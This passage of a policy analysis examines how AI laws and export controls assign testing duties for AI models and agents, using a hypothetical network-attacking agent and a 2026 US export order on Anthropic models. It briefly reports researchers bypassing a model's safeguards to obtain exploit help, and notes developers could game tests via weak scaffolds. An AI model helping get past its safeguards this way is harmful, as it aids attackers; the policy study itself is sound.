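An earlier federal definition combined all three units. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an order published in the Federal Register, defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its weights, requiring at least tens of billions of parameters. The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk, or be easy to modify so that it would. The examples included automated attacks on many kinds of target, which need a system, and "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to weapons, which concerns the people using the model.

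Testing the phrase about non-experts calls for an uplift trial with novices, but an assessor might test California's "expert-level assistance" without any. A model met the 2023 definition even if it had safeguards meant to stop users from reaching its dangerous abilities. The order didn't specify whether adding a scaffold counted as modifying a model.

President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares the order's mandatory review with the voluntary one Trump established in June 2026.

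The newer order covers much less. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks of models' cyber abilities to decide which ones are "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The process doesn't cover biology, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

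The order refers to "AI models" without defining them. A test of advanced hacking needs tools and a scaffold, but the benchmarks are classified, so outsiders can't tell which tools and scaffold the agency uses. A designation might therefore be a poor guide to what the model could do in a stronger private scaffold.

### A small firm's agent under each law

Suppose a 12-person firm sells an agent that finds weaknesses in companies' networks. The firm rents a model from a large developer and adds a scaffold, attack tools and memory, without changing the weights. In the developer's tests, the model broke into one in 20 practice networks. The firm's agent breaks into 12 in 20.

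The model took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the developer's revenue is above $500 million. The firm begins selling the agent in the EU, California and New York in January 2027.

| Law | Model developer | Small firm | User of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluates the model, reduces systemic risks and reports serious incidents | Makes the agent identify itself to people; has further duties from December 2027 if its purpose is high-risk | No duty to test its attack skills |
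| California's SB 53 | Publishes a framework, assesses catastrophic risk and reports incidents | None | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California, with faster reporting and a disclosure statement | None | None |
| US order of June 2026 | May offer the model for testing | None | None, but prosecutors must prioritise AI-assisted break-ins |

In the EU, the firm is the provider of a system, and the developer remains the provider of the model because the firm has done no training. The developer must give the firm documents about the model's capabilities and limits, including its acceptable-use policy.

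The firm's clearest duty is disclosure, which is unrelated to how well the agent attacks networks. If the agent sends test emails to a client's staff, it must tell them that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting, under Commission guidance that Mayer Brown describes. The rule does not cover an agent that communicates only with other machines, according to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*.

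If the model's developer sold the same agent, it would have the duties for both the model and the system. It would also deal with one supervisor, because the Commission's AI Office enforces the transparency rules for systems whose provider also made the model, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The small firm's agent would usually come under another authority.

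SB 53 covers the agent only through the duties it places on the model's developer. "Deploying" a model includes making it available for "combination with other software", and harm from such a combination is excluded from catastrophic risk only if the model didn't materially contribute to it. The developer should therefore consider foreseeable agents when it assesses catastrophic risk. But the developer owes a new public report only when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The firm's scaffold changes neither the weights nor the developer's product, so it doesn't trigger a new report.

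The firm would have no duties under SB 53, even with $50 billion in revenue, because it hasn't trained a frontier model. If the agent caused a catastrophe, the developer would have to report it within 15 days of discovering it. The firm might know earlier and could report it as a member of the public, but wouldn't have to.

The June 2026 order also places no obligations on the firm, including any duty to test the agent before selling it. Its instruction to prosecutors concerns people who use AI to break into computers illegally, so it applies to the attacker after an attack.

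Apart from possible high-risk duties in the EU, none of these laws requires anyone to test the finished agent before its release. The developer assesses the model but may never see the scaffold, and the firm that has the scaffold has no duty to assess what the finished agent can do. The developer could address this by contract, requiring customers to report large gains in cyber performance and cutting off those who don't. That works if the firm rents the model, but the developer can't cut off a firm that has downloaded it.

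The gap is wider with a smaller model. Suppose the firm downloads one trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, and its agent still breaks into 12 of 20 networks. California's and New York's laws then impose no duties on anyone. In the EU, the Commission could designate the model because of its autonomy or tools, but the duties would fall on the company that trained it, which may have had no part in building the agent. If the Commission doesn't designate the model, nobody has to assess systemic risk.

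New York's law preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else is responsible for a harm. If a small firm builds an agent on the developer's model, then after an attack involving the agent, the developer could blame the firm for releasing a dangerous agent, even though the law never required the firm to test it.

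## What export controls name: items, knowledge, persons and uses

Export controls might give the small firm a duty that the AI laws don't. They require a government licence to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Governments developed them for weapons and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The rules divide a dangerous capability into parts and can attach a duty to each: a machine, the program that runs it, the knowledge needed to build it, the person who receives it and that person's purpose.

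The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which contain most US dual-use rules. The 42 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on common lists of items, which each country puts into its own law. The EU does this through its 2021 dual-use regulation, which also covers technical help and some unlisted items.

### One fermenter and nine terms

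A fermenter is a tank for growing microbes. Vaccine makers use fermenters, and a weapons programme could too. The US list covers those that hold at least 20 litres and can grow dangerous microbes without releasing them into the air.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | A physical good, software or technology | The tank, its control program and its blueprints are three items |
| Software | One or more stored programs | The control program |
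| Technology | Information necessary to develop, produce or use an item | The blueprints |
| Required | Limited to the part "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance | How to seal the tank, but not how to weld its legs |
| Specially designed | Developed with the properties that bring an item under control, or made for use with a controlled item, with exceptions | A seal made for this tank, but not an ordinary bolt |
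| Technical assistance | Help with repair, development, manufacture or testing, including advice and training | An engineer coaching a foreign client by telephone |
| Deemed export | Release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country | Showing the blueprints to a foreign colleague in Boston |
| End use | What the recipient does with the item | Making a vaccine, or a weapon |
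| End user | Whoever finally uses the item abroad | The laboratory, but not the shipping agent |

The EAR illustrates "required" with a product that needs a licence if it runs at 400 megahertz or faster. Three production methods together get the product to only 399 megahertz, and adding two more gets it to 400. Only the last two methods are "required", so a manufacturer can share the first three freely. The test depends on separating the dangerous part from the rest, which is much harder with a language model because the same weights help with both ticket software and attacks on it.

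The Wassenaar and EU control lists use the phrase "specially designed" without defining it. The US definition has exceptions, including one for software developed for general purposes, so a US control that depends on the phrase would probably not cover a general-purpose language model.

A buyer can also stay just below a list's performance levels. Four 15-litre fermenters hold 60 litres in total, but none is on the list. Both the US and the EU have catch-all rules for such cases. An American exporter who knows that an unlisted fermenter is for a biological weapon needs a licence. A European exporter who knows this must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that the item is for such a use, and officials can infer this awareness from a deliberate effort not to find out. Americans may also need a licence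 to help a foreign weapons programme, even if they supply no controlled items.

### The dispute over intrusion software

The Wassenaar countries added intrusion software to their lists in December 2013, amid concern about companies selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. They defined it as software that is specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that also extracts or changes data or makes a program run someone else's instructions. Spyware that hides from an antivirus program and copies a person's messages would qualify.

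The export control lists cover equipment and software for generating, commanding or delivering intrusion software such as spyware, and technology for developing it. They don't control the intrusion software itself. If they did, a traveller with an infected phone might be exporting it.

Security researchers objected mainly to the control on technology. To show that a flaw is serious, a researcher often writes an exploit, a small program that takes advantage of it, and explains the exploit to the software's maker. If the maker was abroad, that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software and need a licence, and the flaw would remain unfixed during the wait. BIS received almost 300 comments on a 2015 proposal to adopt the controls and never put that version into force. The same year, Hewlett-Packard's vulnerability researchers pulled out of a hacking contest in Tokyo,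 citing the difficulty of getting licences in time.

In December 2017 the Wassenaar countries narrowed the wording for tools and exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the control on technology. The US adopted the amended controls in 2022, with a licence exception for many cybersecurity exports. Exporters can't use the exception if they have reason to know that the recipient will use the item on a system without its owner's permission.

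The exclusion for disclosure depends on the recipient and the purpose. A researcher can send an explanation of a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, but may need a licence to sell the same explanation to a spyware company abroad. Testing only the explanation, or a model that wrote it, could not show which case applies.

The amended controls could reverse the result under the AI laws for the small firm with the network-attacking agent. The model it rents is general-purpose and probably not on the list. But the firm built its scaffold and attack tools to break into networks, so they might well be "specially designed" to generate or deliver intrusion software. The duty to get a licence would then fall on the firm, as the company that assembled the system. That duty would not depend on how well the system works, so an agent that breaks into one of 20 practice networks would need a licence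 on the same terms as one that breaks into 12.

### Biology as a list of separate parts

For biology, the US and EU lists follow those of the Australia Group, a separate arrangement on chemical and biological weapons. The US list has entries for each part of the work:

| Part | What the US list covers |
|---|---|
| Agents | Named viruses, bacteria and toxins |
| Genetic material | Sequences that carry the harmful traits of listed agents |
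| Equipment | Fermenters like the one above, and automated machines that build DNA more than 1,500 letters long with an error rate below 5% |
| Software | Programs for those machines that can design and build working genetic elements from sequence data |
| Know-how | Technology required to develop or produce listed agents or equipment |

This gives officials several chances to stop a weapons programme, because a supplier might refuse to sell the DNA machine even if the buyer already has the know-how. It also means each licence application may show only one part of the programme. A risk assessment built the same way could record that an AI is good at designing sequences and at troubleshooting laboratory work without anyone asking what a team could do with both.

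The know-how entry is the closest to what a chatbot provides. Published information is outside the EAR, so a developer could argue that its model mostly repeats textbooks and papers. That argument is weaker for advice on why a particular experiment failed, because such advice may never have been published. The entry also applies whether or not the recipient can use the information, so export law would treat a controlled protocol the same way if it went to an experienced virologist or to a novice like those in the Active Site trial, few of whom could finish the laboratory work.

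Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) warn in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that rules meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the danger. They note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed in mid-2025 that their models often exceeded human experts in biology. The deemed-export rule could backfire because a company testing whether its model gives out controlled know-how might need a licence before showing the answers to a foreign employee, who may be the person best able to judge them.

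### The short life of the control on model weights

In January 2025, BIS put AI models on the US list for the first time. Its AI Diffusion Rule created entry 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The entry covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same figure California later adopted. It did not cover scaffolds, conversations with a hosted model or any measured ability.

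BIS excluded open weights and also closed models less powerful than the best open one. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a forum post, objects that this left most open-source development outside the system. The second exclusion was practical, since a licence can't keep a weaker model's abilities from people who can download a stronger one. But that exclusion also made the baseline depend on what other developers published, as in the dispute over marginal risk. Each stronger open release would have lifted the control from more closed models, even if they were as dangerous as before.

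Compliance with the control was due from 15 May 2025, according to JD Supra, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced two days earlier that it would rescind the rule. The rule stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it and confirmed that BIS had never enforced it. Model weights therefore no longer have their own entry on the US list, though the catch-all rules could still apply to closed weights that a company sends abroad.

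### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement covered sending either model abroad, transferring it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the order as covering access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

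Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The order went much further than the second ground suggests, because it covered foreigners from every country, whatever the use.

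Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS fairly regularly uses such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. The breadth and object of this order were new. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the letter as covering "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". The two products are one model with different safeguards, so the letter in effect named two systems.

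#### Weights, answers or access

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written before the letter became public, Rozenshtein (2026) listed three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, the model's dangerous answers, or any use of the running model.

A control on weights fits export law best, but it would not have covered ordinary users, because a hosted model's weights stay on the company's servers. It would mainly have affected foreign employees, including some who were needed to fix the problem. A control on answers could rely on the legal definition of "technology", since an explanation of how to build an attack tool may be information necessary to develop a controlled item. But Commerce would have had to specify which answers and which items it meant, and the letter specified neither.

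The legal objections are strongest on access. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that using software over the internet is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. *Harvard Law Review* adds that someone who types a question into Fable never sees its weights, architecture or source code, and that BIS stated in 2016 that merely potential access to technology doesn't count as releasing it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

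Commerce could reply that a user can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on a very large number of its answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. *Harvard Law Review* answers with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

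The objections seem stronger under existing law. But access is the right thing to worry about when considering the danger, because someone can use Mythos 5 to attack a network without ever seeing its weights. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, and no court seems to have settled the question.

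#### What changed before Commerce lifted the controls

The controls came off in two steps, and neither required a less capable model. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for releasing Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. The licence requirement now depended on the end user, so the same system needed a licence for one foreign engineer but not for another.

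Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after changing its safeguards. The problem began with a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the model's protections and got it to identify several software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI that detects and blocks harmful requests, and that the classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to major new models, faster warnings about bypasses, and staff and computing resources for joint research.

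Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and both products returned the next day, although Mythos 5 was still available only to approved organisations. Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Commerce does not appear to have published that evaluation or a standard that the safeguards had to meet, so it is unclear how much the classifier mattered compared with Anthropic's promises.

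It is also unclear whether the reported bypass showed anything unusual. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. According to former White House AI adviser David Sacks, as reported by Rozenshtein, the government's position was that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress in effect requested the missing baseline by asking whether other public models had the same capability and whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard.

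BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, testified in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that such letters don't need the interdepartmental review that licence applications get. S&P Global (2026) also reports that Kessler said companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of models if they don't follow the June executive order. That gives the order's voluntary testing scheme some force, but developers can't tell from it what result would lead to a letter. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had still not published the scheme or made clear which models it covers.

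Of the two cyber cases, the slower one was easier to scrutinize. The Wassenaar countries took four years to correct their entry on intrusion software, but researchers could read the text and explain what was wrong with it. Commerce imposed and withdrew its controls on Anthropic in 18 days, but outsiders still can't tell what would have counted as passing.

### Where the analogy holds for hosted models

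A company that hosts its model is like an exporter that can still monitor its goods after delivery. It can see the account, the requests and often the payment, and can cut a customer off, so duties that depend on the user and the use are practical for it. A rule could require a provider to stop serving a customer once the provider knows, in the EAR's broad sense, that the customer is attacking networks without permission. Such a catch-all would cover a scaffold that nobody had thought of when the rule was written. Vetted-user programmes, which give approved customers fewer restrictions, already rely on the same control over access.

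But a company can know an account without knowing the person using it, as Anthropic's shutdown showed. Nationality is also a poor guide to the threats in company safety frameworks. The June letter required a licence for a Canadian hospital's security team to use Fable, but not for an American planning an attack.

This follows from what export control is for. It regulates the movement of things across borders and to foreigners, so the same capability can attract a duty or escape one depending on how it travels. The small firm's agent might fare as follows under the US rules, if its scaffold is on the list:

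| What the firm does | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Sends the program to a bank in Brazil | An export, though the cybersecurity exception may apply if the bank tests its own network |
| Lets the same bank log in to the agent on a US server | Traditionally a service, so no export |
| Publishes the program for anyone to download | Outside the EAR |
| Sells it to a criminal gang in Ohio | No export |

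The agent is equally capable in every row. The bank is the least dangerous of these customers, yet supplying it is the only case where export law would clearly apply. Other laws may apply to the sale in Ohio. An export licence can't substitute for an assessment of what the agent can do.

Export lists contain capability levels, such as 20 litres or 400 megahertz. These work because a buyer can't easily increase a tank's volume by changing how it is used. A model's score depends on its scaffold and budget, so the same weights could fall on either side of a limit. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical parameters that concern it and publish a control in a temporary category for items not yet on the main list. To be usable, that control would have to specify the test conditions as well as the score.

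### Where it fails for open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't close a user's account or check who the end users are, and it may not know that a particular person has the model. Publication also takes the weights outside the EAR, including most of its catch-all rules. A government could change that, but an article in Just Security argues that controls on open models would force developers to check every recipient, which would end open access and do little about domestic misuse.

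Export controls can still restrict what people do after the item itself can no longer be controlled. An American consultant who knowingly helps a foreign weapons programme adapt a downloaded model may still need a licence, because the US rule covers the help whether or not the model is a controlled item. The EU's rule on technical assistance is narrower, since it mainly concerns listed items and exempts information in the public domain. Both kinds of rule can apply to a skilled helper, but neither can do much to stop someone who works alone with a public scaffold.

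Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Computing hardware is an obvious candidate, because even a free model needs chips to run. The November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if the exporter knows the centre will provide a significant volume of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that takes on such customers later may also need a licence. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, so the rule depends on the use as well as the item and the user.

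It also shows that regulators can deal with remote access by attaching the duty to the chips, without treating every online session as an export. This approach is far better suited to slowing the training of a new model by a large foreign company than to stopping an attack with an existing one. Even if an attack with an open model cost ten times the $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed against Zero Energy, it would use too little computing to trigger a rule about significant volumes.

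## Deciding which unit should trigger duties

A rule-maker who wants an AI agent tested before attackers use it has to choose which fact triggers the duty to test. It could be the amount of computing used to train the model, the result of a system test, the result of a trial with people, or the size of the company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for the state's governor, suggests checking how early the fact can be known, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it. A good trigger is also closely tied to the harm, cheap to measure, hard to game, and clear about who must act.

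| Criterion | Training compute | System test | Team trial | Company's AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to harm | Distant | Close if the AI does the work | Close if people do the work | Distant |
| Timing | Before training | Days or weeks before release | Often after release | Before training |
| Cost | Very low | Low to moderate | Up to about $2 million | Very low |
| Repeatability | High, with fixed counting rules | High, with fixed settings | Low | High |
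| Ease of gaming | Moderate | Easy if the company picks the scaffold | Easy if the company picks the recruits | Harder |
| Duty-holder | The developer | The developer or the system's builder | Nobody obvious | The company |

The cheap, early triggers are poor measures of danger, and the better measures arrive later and cost more.

### Thresholds on the model

The case for using training compute as the trigger is mostly administrative. A developer budgets for compute before training starts, so it knows in advance that the rule will apply. A regulator needs only one figure, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that no existing scheme has an independent technical way to check what developers report.

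That figure is hard to calculate. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list questions a statute would have to settle, such as whether to count the computing used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that the developer restarts from a saved copy. A developer near the threshold would prefer the answers that keep it below. It could also build the model differently to stay below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for reaching frontier abilities below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using unusually large amounts of computing when the model answers.

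A fixed threshold also covers more models every year as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) considers a threshold that moves with the largest model, for example by covering every model within a factor of ten of it. If the largest model took 10^27 operations to train, the threshold would be 10^26, and it would rise to 10^27 once somebody trained a model with 10^28. That keeps the list of covered models short, but a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would drop off it while remaining just as useful to an attacker.

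A law could instead base duties on a model's dangerous abilities, which are more closely tied to the harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities. A regulator can remove most of that incentive by requiring every developer above some other threshold to test for them. Training compute is good enough for that threshold, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes that it may work best as a cheap first filter for deciding who needs closer scrutiny.

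### Thresholds on the system

The case for a system trigger is strong in cybersecurity. When AISI ran the Astra models against its Zero Energy network, it tested the system that would carry out a real attack, and each success cost a few hundred dollars. But a company can lower its own score by choosing a poor scaffold or a small token budget. A rule can limit this by having an outside evaluator choose the settings or by counting the best result from several public scaffolds.

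Deciding who should run the test is harder. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) call anyone who fine-tunes, scaffolds or otherwise modifies somebody else's model a "downstream developer". They cite one hosting site with more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others, and a Microsoft service that grew from over 1,000 customer organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. A downstream developer may know too little about the underlying model to judge the risk, while the original developer can't predict every modification. Williams and colleagues would therefore first place duties on the original developers, who could restrict some modifications. They would add direct duties for downstream developers only where those developers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

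Goemans and colleagues give builders a larger role. They argue that if a coding assistant or general-purpose agent is significantly more capable than its base model, its provider is best placed to take at least some responsibility, and could run evaluations and add safeguards as model developers do. The model's developer would help by explaining what its own tests covered. They concede that it is difficult to identify the relevant builders in such a large and varied group.

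One solution is to define the group by the tools its products can operate. For example, a rule could cover anyone who sells an agent with tools for breaking into networks. That would include the 12-person security firm in the earlier example and exclude a language-learning app built on the same model. The definition should refer to the tools rather than the sales material, because otherwise the firm could avoid the rule by calling its product a general assistant.

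Cloud providers, which rent out the computers many of these systems run on, are another possible checkpoint. Goemans and colleagues describe checking customers' identities, scanning a limited set of workloads for signs of misuse, and watching for unusual patterns of computing. They think these methods are most promising together. For example, a warning about dangerous content that coincides with a jump in computing might justify looking at particular logs. But they accept that privacy law, confidential workloads and cost are serious obstacles, and that misuse may not take enough computing to stand out. An attack that costs $168 probably wouldn't use enough to be noticed. Cloud checks are therefore better suited to catching misuse than to deciding which systems need an assessment.

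Goemans and colleagues also acknowledge the wider criticism that adding rules for systems, companies and cloud services now would spread resources thin and create a patchwork of rules. They reply that waiting until model-level rules have clearly failed would leave governments unprepared. Both points favour starting with a narrow group, such as sellers of attack tools, and extending the duties only if dangerous systems appear elsewhere.

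### Trials with people

For most weapons thresholds, a trigger based on how human-model teams perform is closest to the harm, because only a trial with people directly measures whether an AI helps novices do laboratory work. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that regulators require developers to report the uplift their models may provide, and that evaluators make studies of people using AI a standard part of cybersecurity assessments.

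A duty to report uplift is more practical than a rule that applies only once a trial finds uplift. Such a rule would have no effect until the trial ended, and RAND published its own trial about four months after it ended. A company could also get a reassuring result by recruiting the wrong people, keeping the sessions short or testing so few participants that only a huge effect would show. A vaguely worded threshold can also let a company avoid the rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* marked down a company whose thresholds referred to "material uplift" in such studies without specifying how much uplift was material.

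The recruits in a trial stand in for criminals, who won't file a report, so the law would have to place the duty on the developer. The developer should have to publish the recruits' skills, the tools each group had, the trial's dates and the uncertainty interval, so that readers could recognise a weak trial.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose attaching duties to the company instead of to a model or its uses. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

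One argument for placing duties on companies is that they change more slowly than their products. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers adjust their models' weights almost weekly, and that future models may learn continuously. If the duties applied to the company, a developer could report new dangerous abilities at regular intervals without anyone having to decide which update counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this approach with finance, where a bank's failure can make a safe product risky overnight, and contrast it with medicines, which regulators approve one at a time.

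A rule that applies to a whole company can also cover dangers that no test of a single model would find, such as a rival stealing a secret training method or an employee sabotaging the company's security. In another example, a developer has a highly capable agent with no knowledge of dangerous biology and a weaker model with that knowledge. Each might pass its own assessment, but the two could be dangerous together.

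Companies might try to avoid the threshold by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. They admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous systems from smaller developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cautions against relying on general measures of company size for a similar reason. A headcount threshold could miss a small but important developer, as DeepSeek was, and include a large manufacturer that is only trying AI out. A threshold for AI spending would exclude the manufacturer, but it could still miss DeepSeek and would certainly miss the 12-person firm. Goemans and colleagues add that company rules do little about open weights, may favour established firms and can turn into paperwork.

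Two related proposals would give private bodies much of the regulatory work. Ball would let developers choose to be certified by competing private organisations that the government authorises. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection makes a separate duty for system builders more important, because if the customer were a small firm whose agent robbed a ticket seller, the victim might be able to sue only the firm or the thief. Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation, under consideration in the US executive branch, whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Critics expect that the industry would capture it or that its rules would be stifling.

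Company-level measures such as spending are a good trigger for a duty to test, because a developer whose spending obliges it to test gains nothing by avoiding the tests. But they are poorly suited to deciding who must add safeguards, since two companies with equal budgets can have models that differ greatly in danger, and only testing can reveal which model needs stronger protections.

### What a threefold rule would catch

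Suppose 1,000 attackers each try once a year to steal money from ticket sellers. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Help available | Success rate | Successful attacks a year | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10 | 1 times |
| Chatbot | 1.5% | 15 | 1.5 times |
| Agent | 20% | 200 | 20 times |

A rule imposes duties once AI raises the success rate to three times the baseline, here 3%. Only the test with the agent triggers it, though the same model could be inside both products. A company that tested only the chatbot would therefore have no further duties, even if its model could support 200 thefts a year.

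The agent is also much easier to measure. A trial would need about 7,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a 1.5% success rate from 1%, while fifty runs of the agent would produce about ten successes. The baseline still has to come from people, but it can be rough. If two out of 200 unaided participants succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 3.6%. Three times the top of that range is about 11%, still well below the agent's 20%.

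Now suppose the chatbot also persuades more people to try, so that 2,000 attackers use it. At the same 1.5% success rate, they carry out 30 successful attacks, three times as many as before AI, but the rule doesn't apply because it depends only on the success rate.

The newcomers will probably be less skilled, which can hide the problem further. If the original 1,000 attackers still succeed 1.5% of the time and the 1,000 newcomers only 0.3%, there are 15 + 3 = 18 thefts, nearly double the number without AI. But the average success rate is 0.9%, slightly below the 1% for attackers without AI. Someone who compared only the success rates of real attackers would conclude that AI had made them less likely to succeed.

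Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, express the missing factors in a formula:

Expected harm = N × P × h

The expected harm in a year from each route is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that each succeeds and h the average harm from a success. The total added by AI is the sum, across all routes, of the differences between harm with and without AI. The harm with AI is also multiplied by a factor for how the developer releases the model, which is higher for open weights than for a service that only approved customers can use. The input values are illustrative assumptions.

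*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits N into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes. In its models of nine kinds of attack, no single factor accounted for most of the added risk. AI could raise the success rate, the number of attacks or the value of the targets. A trial usually measures only the success rate, because the researchers decide how many people take part.

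A developer can estimate the number of attackers from how long an attack takes. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a developer estimates how long novices would need with and without the AI, and how many would be willing to spend that long. If 1,000 people would give six months to the theft and 2,000 would give one month, an AI that cut the work from six months to one would double the number of attempts.

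Such estimates are very uncertain. When Murray and colleagues consulted nine cybersecurity experts, the experts' estimates varied much more for quantities such as the number of attackers than for probabilities of success. A legal duty shouldn't depend on a guess about how many criminals there will be, but a regulator can allow for the uncertainty by setting the success-rate trigger lower. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) similarly advises building in a margin of safety. If the regulator wants to act before successful attacks triple, and the number of attackers might double, the trigger should be 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 times the baseline success rate. The chatbot's success rate would just reach that trigger, although no affordable trial could confirm it.

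A ratio also doesn't measure how many successful attacks an AI adds. If unaided attackers succeed 40% of the time against small clinics, an AI that always succeeds multiplies the success rate by only 2.5. With 1,000 attackers a year, it adds 600 successful attacks without triggering the rule. With the same number of attackers, a rise from 0.01% to 0.03% triggers the rule but adds only 0.2 successes a year. That increase would be trivial for ticket theft but intolerable for a pandemic. The rule should therefore also limit the number of added successes, based on the harm each one would do.

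The baseline also needs a fixed date. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that moving baselines can let total risk rise unnoticed.

### A layered procedure

A rule-maker can use the cheap triggers to decide who must test, and the expensive measurements to decide who must add protections.

1. **Decide who must test.** The duty covers any developer above a threshold for training compute or AI spending, and anyone who sells an agent with tools on a published list, such as tools for attacking networks. It doesn't depend on a test result, so ignorance is no defence.
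2. **Screen the model.** The developer runs cheap automated tasks in a simple standard scaffold, with safeguards off. A score above a low cut-off leads to a system test.
3. **Test the system.** Testers use several public scaffolds and the budget of the attacker in the threat scenario. If the result crosses the threshold, the duty to add protections begins immediately.
4. **Run a trial with people where their skill is the likely bottleneck.** This applies when the attack includes steps that the system can't do but a person might, such as handling cells in a laboratory or talking an employee into giving up a password.

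The screen's cut-off should be low because missing a dangerous model is much worse than raising a false alarm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that people disagree about how many unnecessary audits they would accept to avoid missing a dangerous system. Here, a false alarm leads to one unnecessary system test, while a miss means a dangerous model gets no further testing. Testers should also run the system test on a few randomly chosen low-scoring models, since otherwise nobody would discover that the screen was missing dangerous ones.

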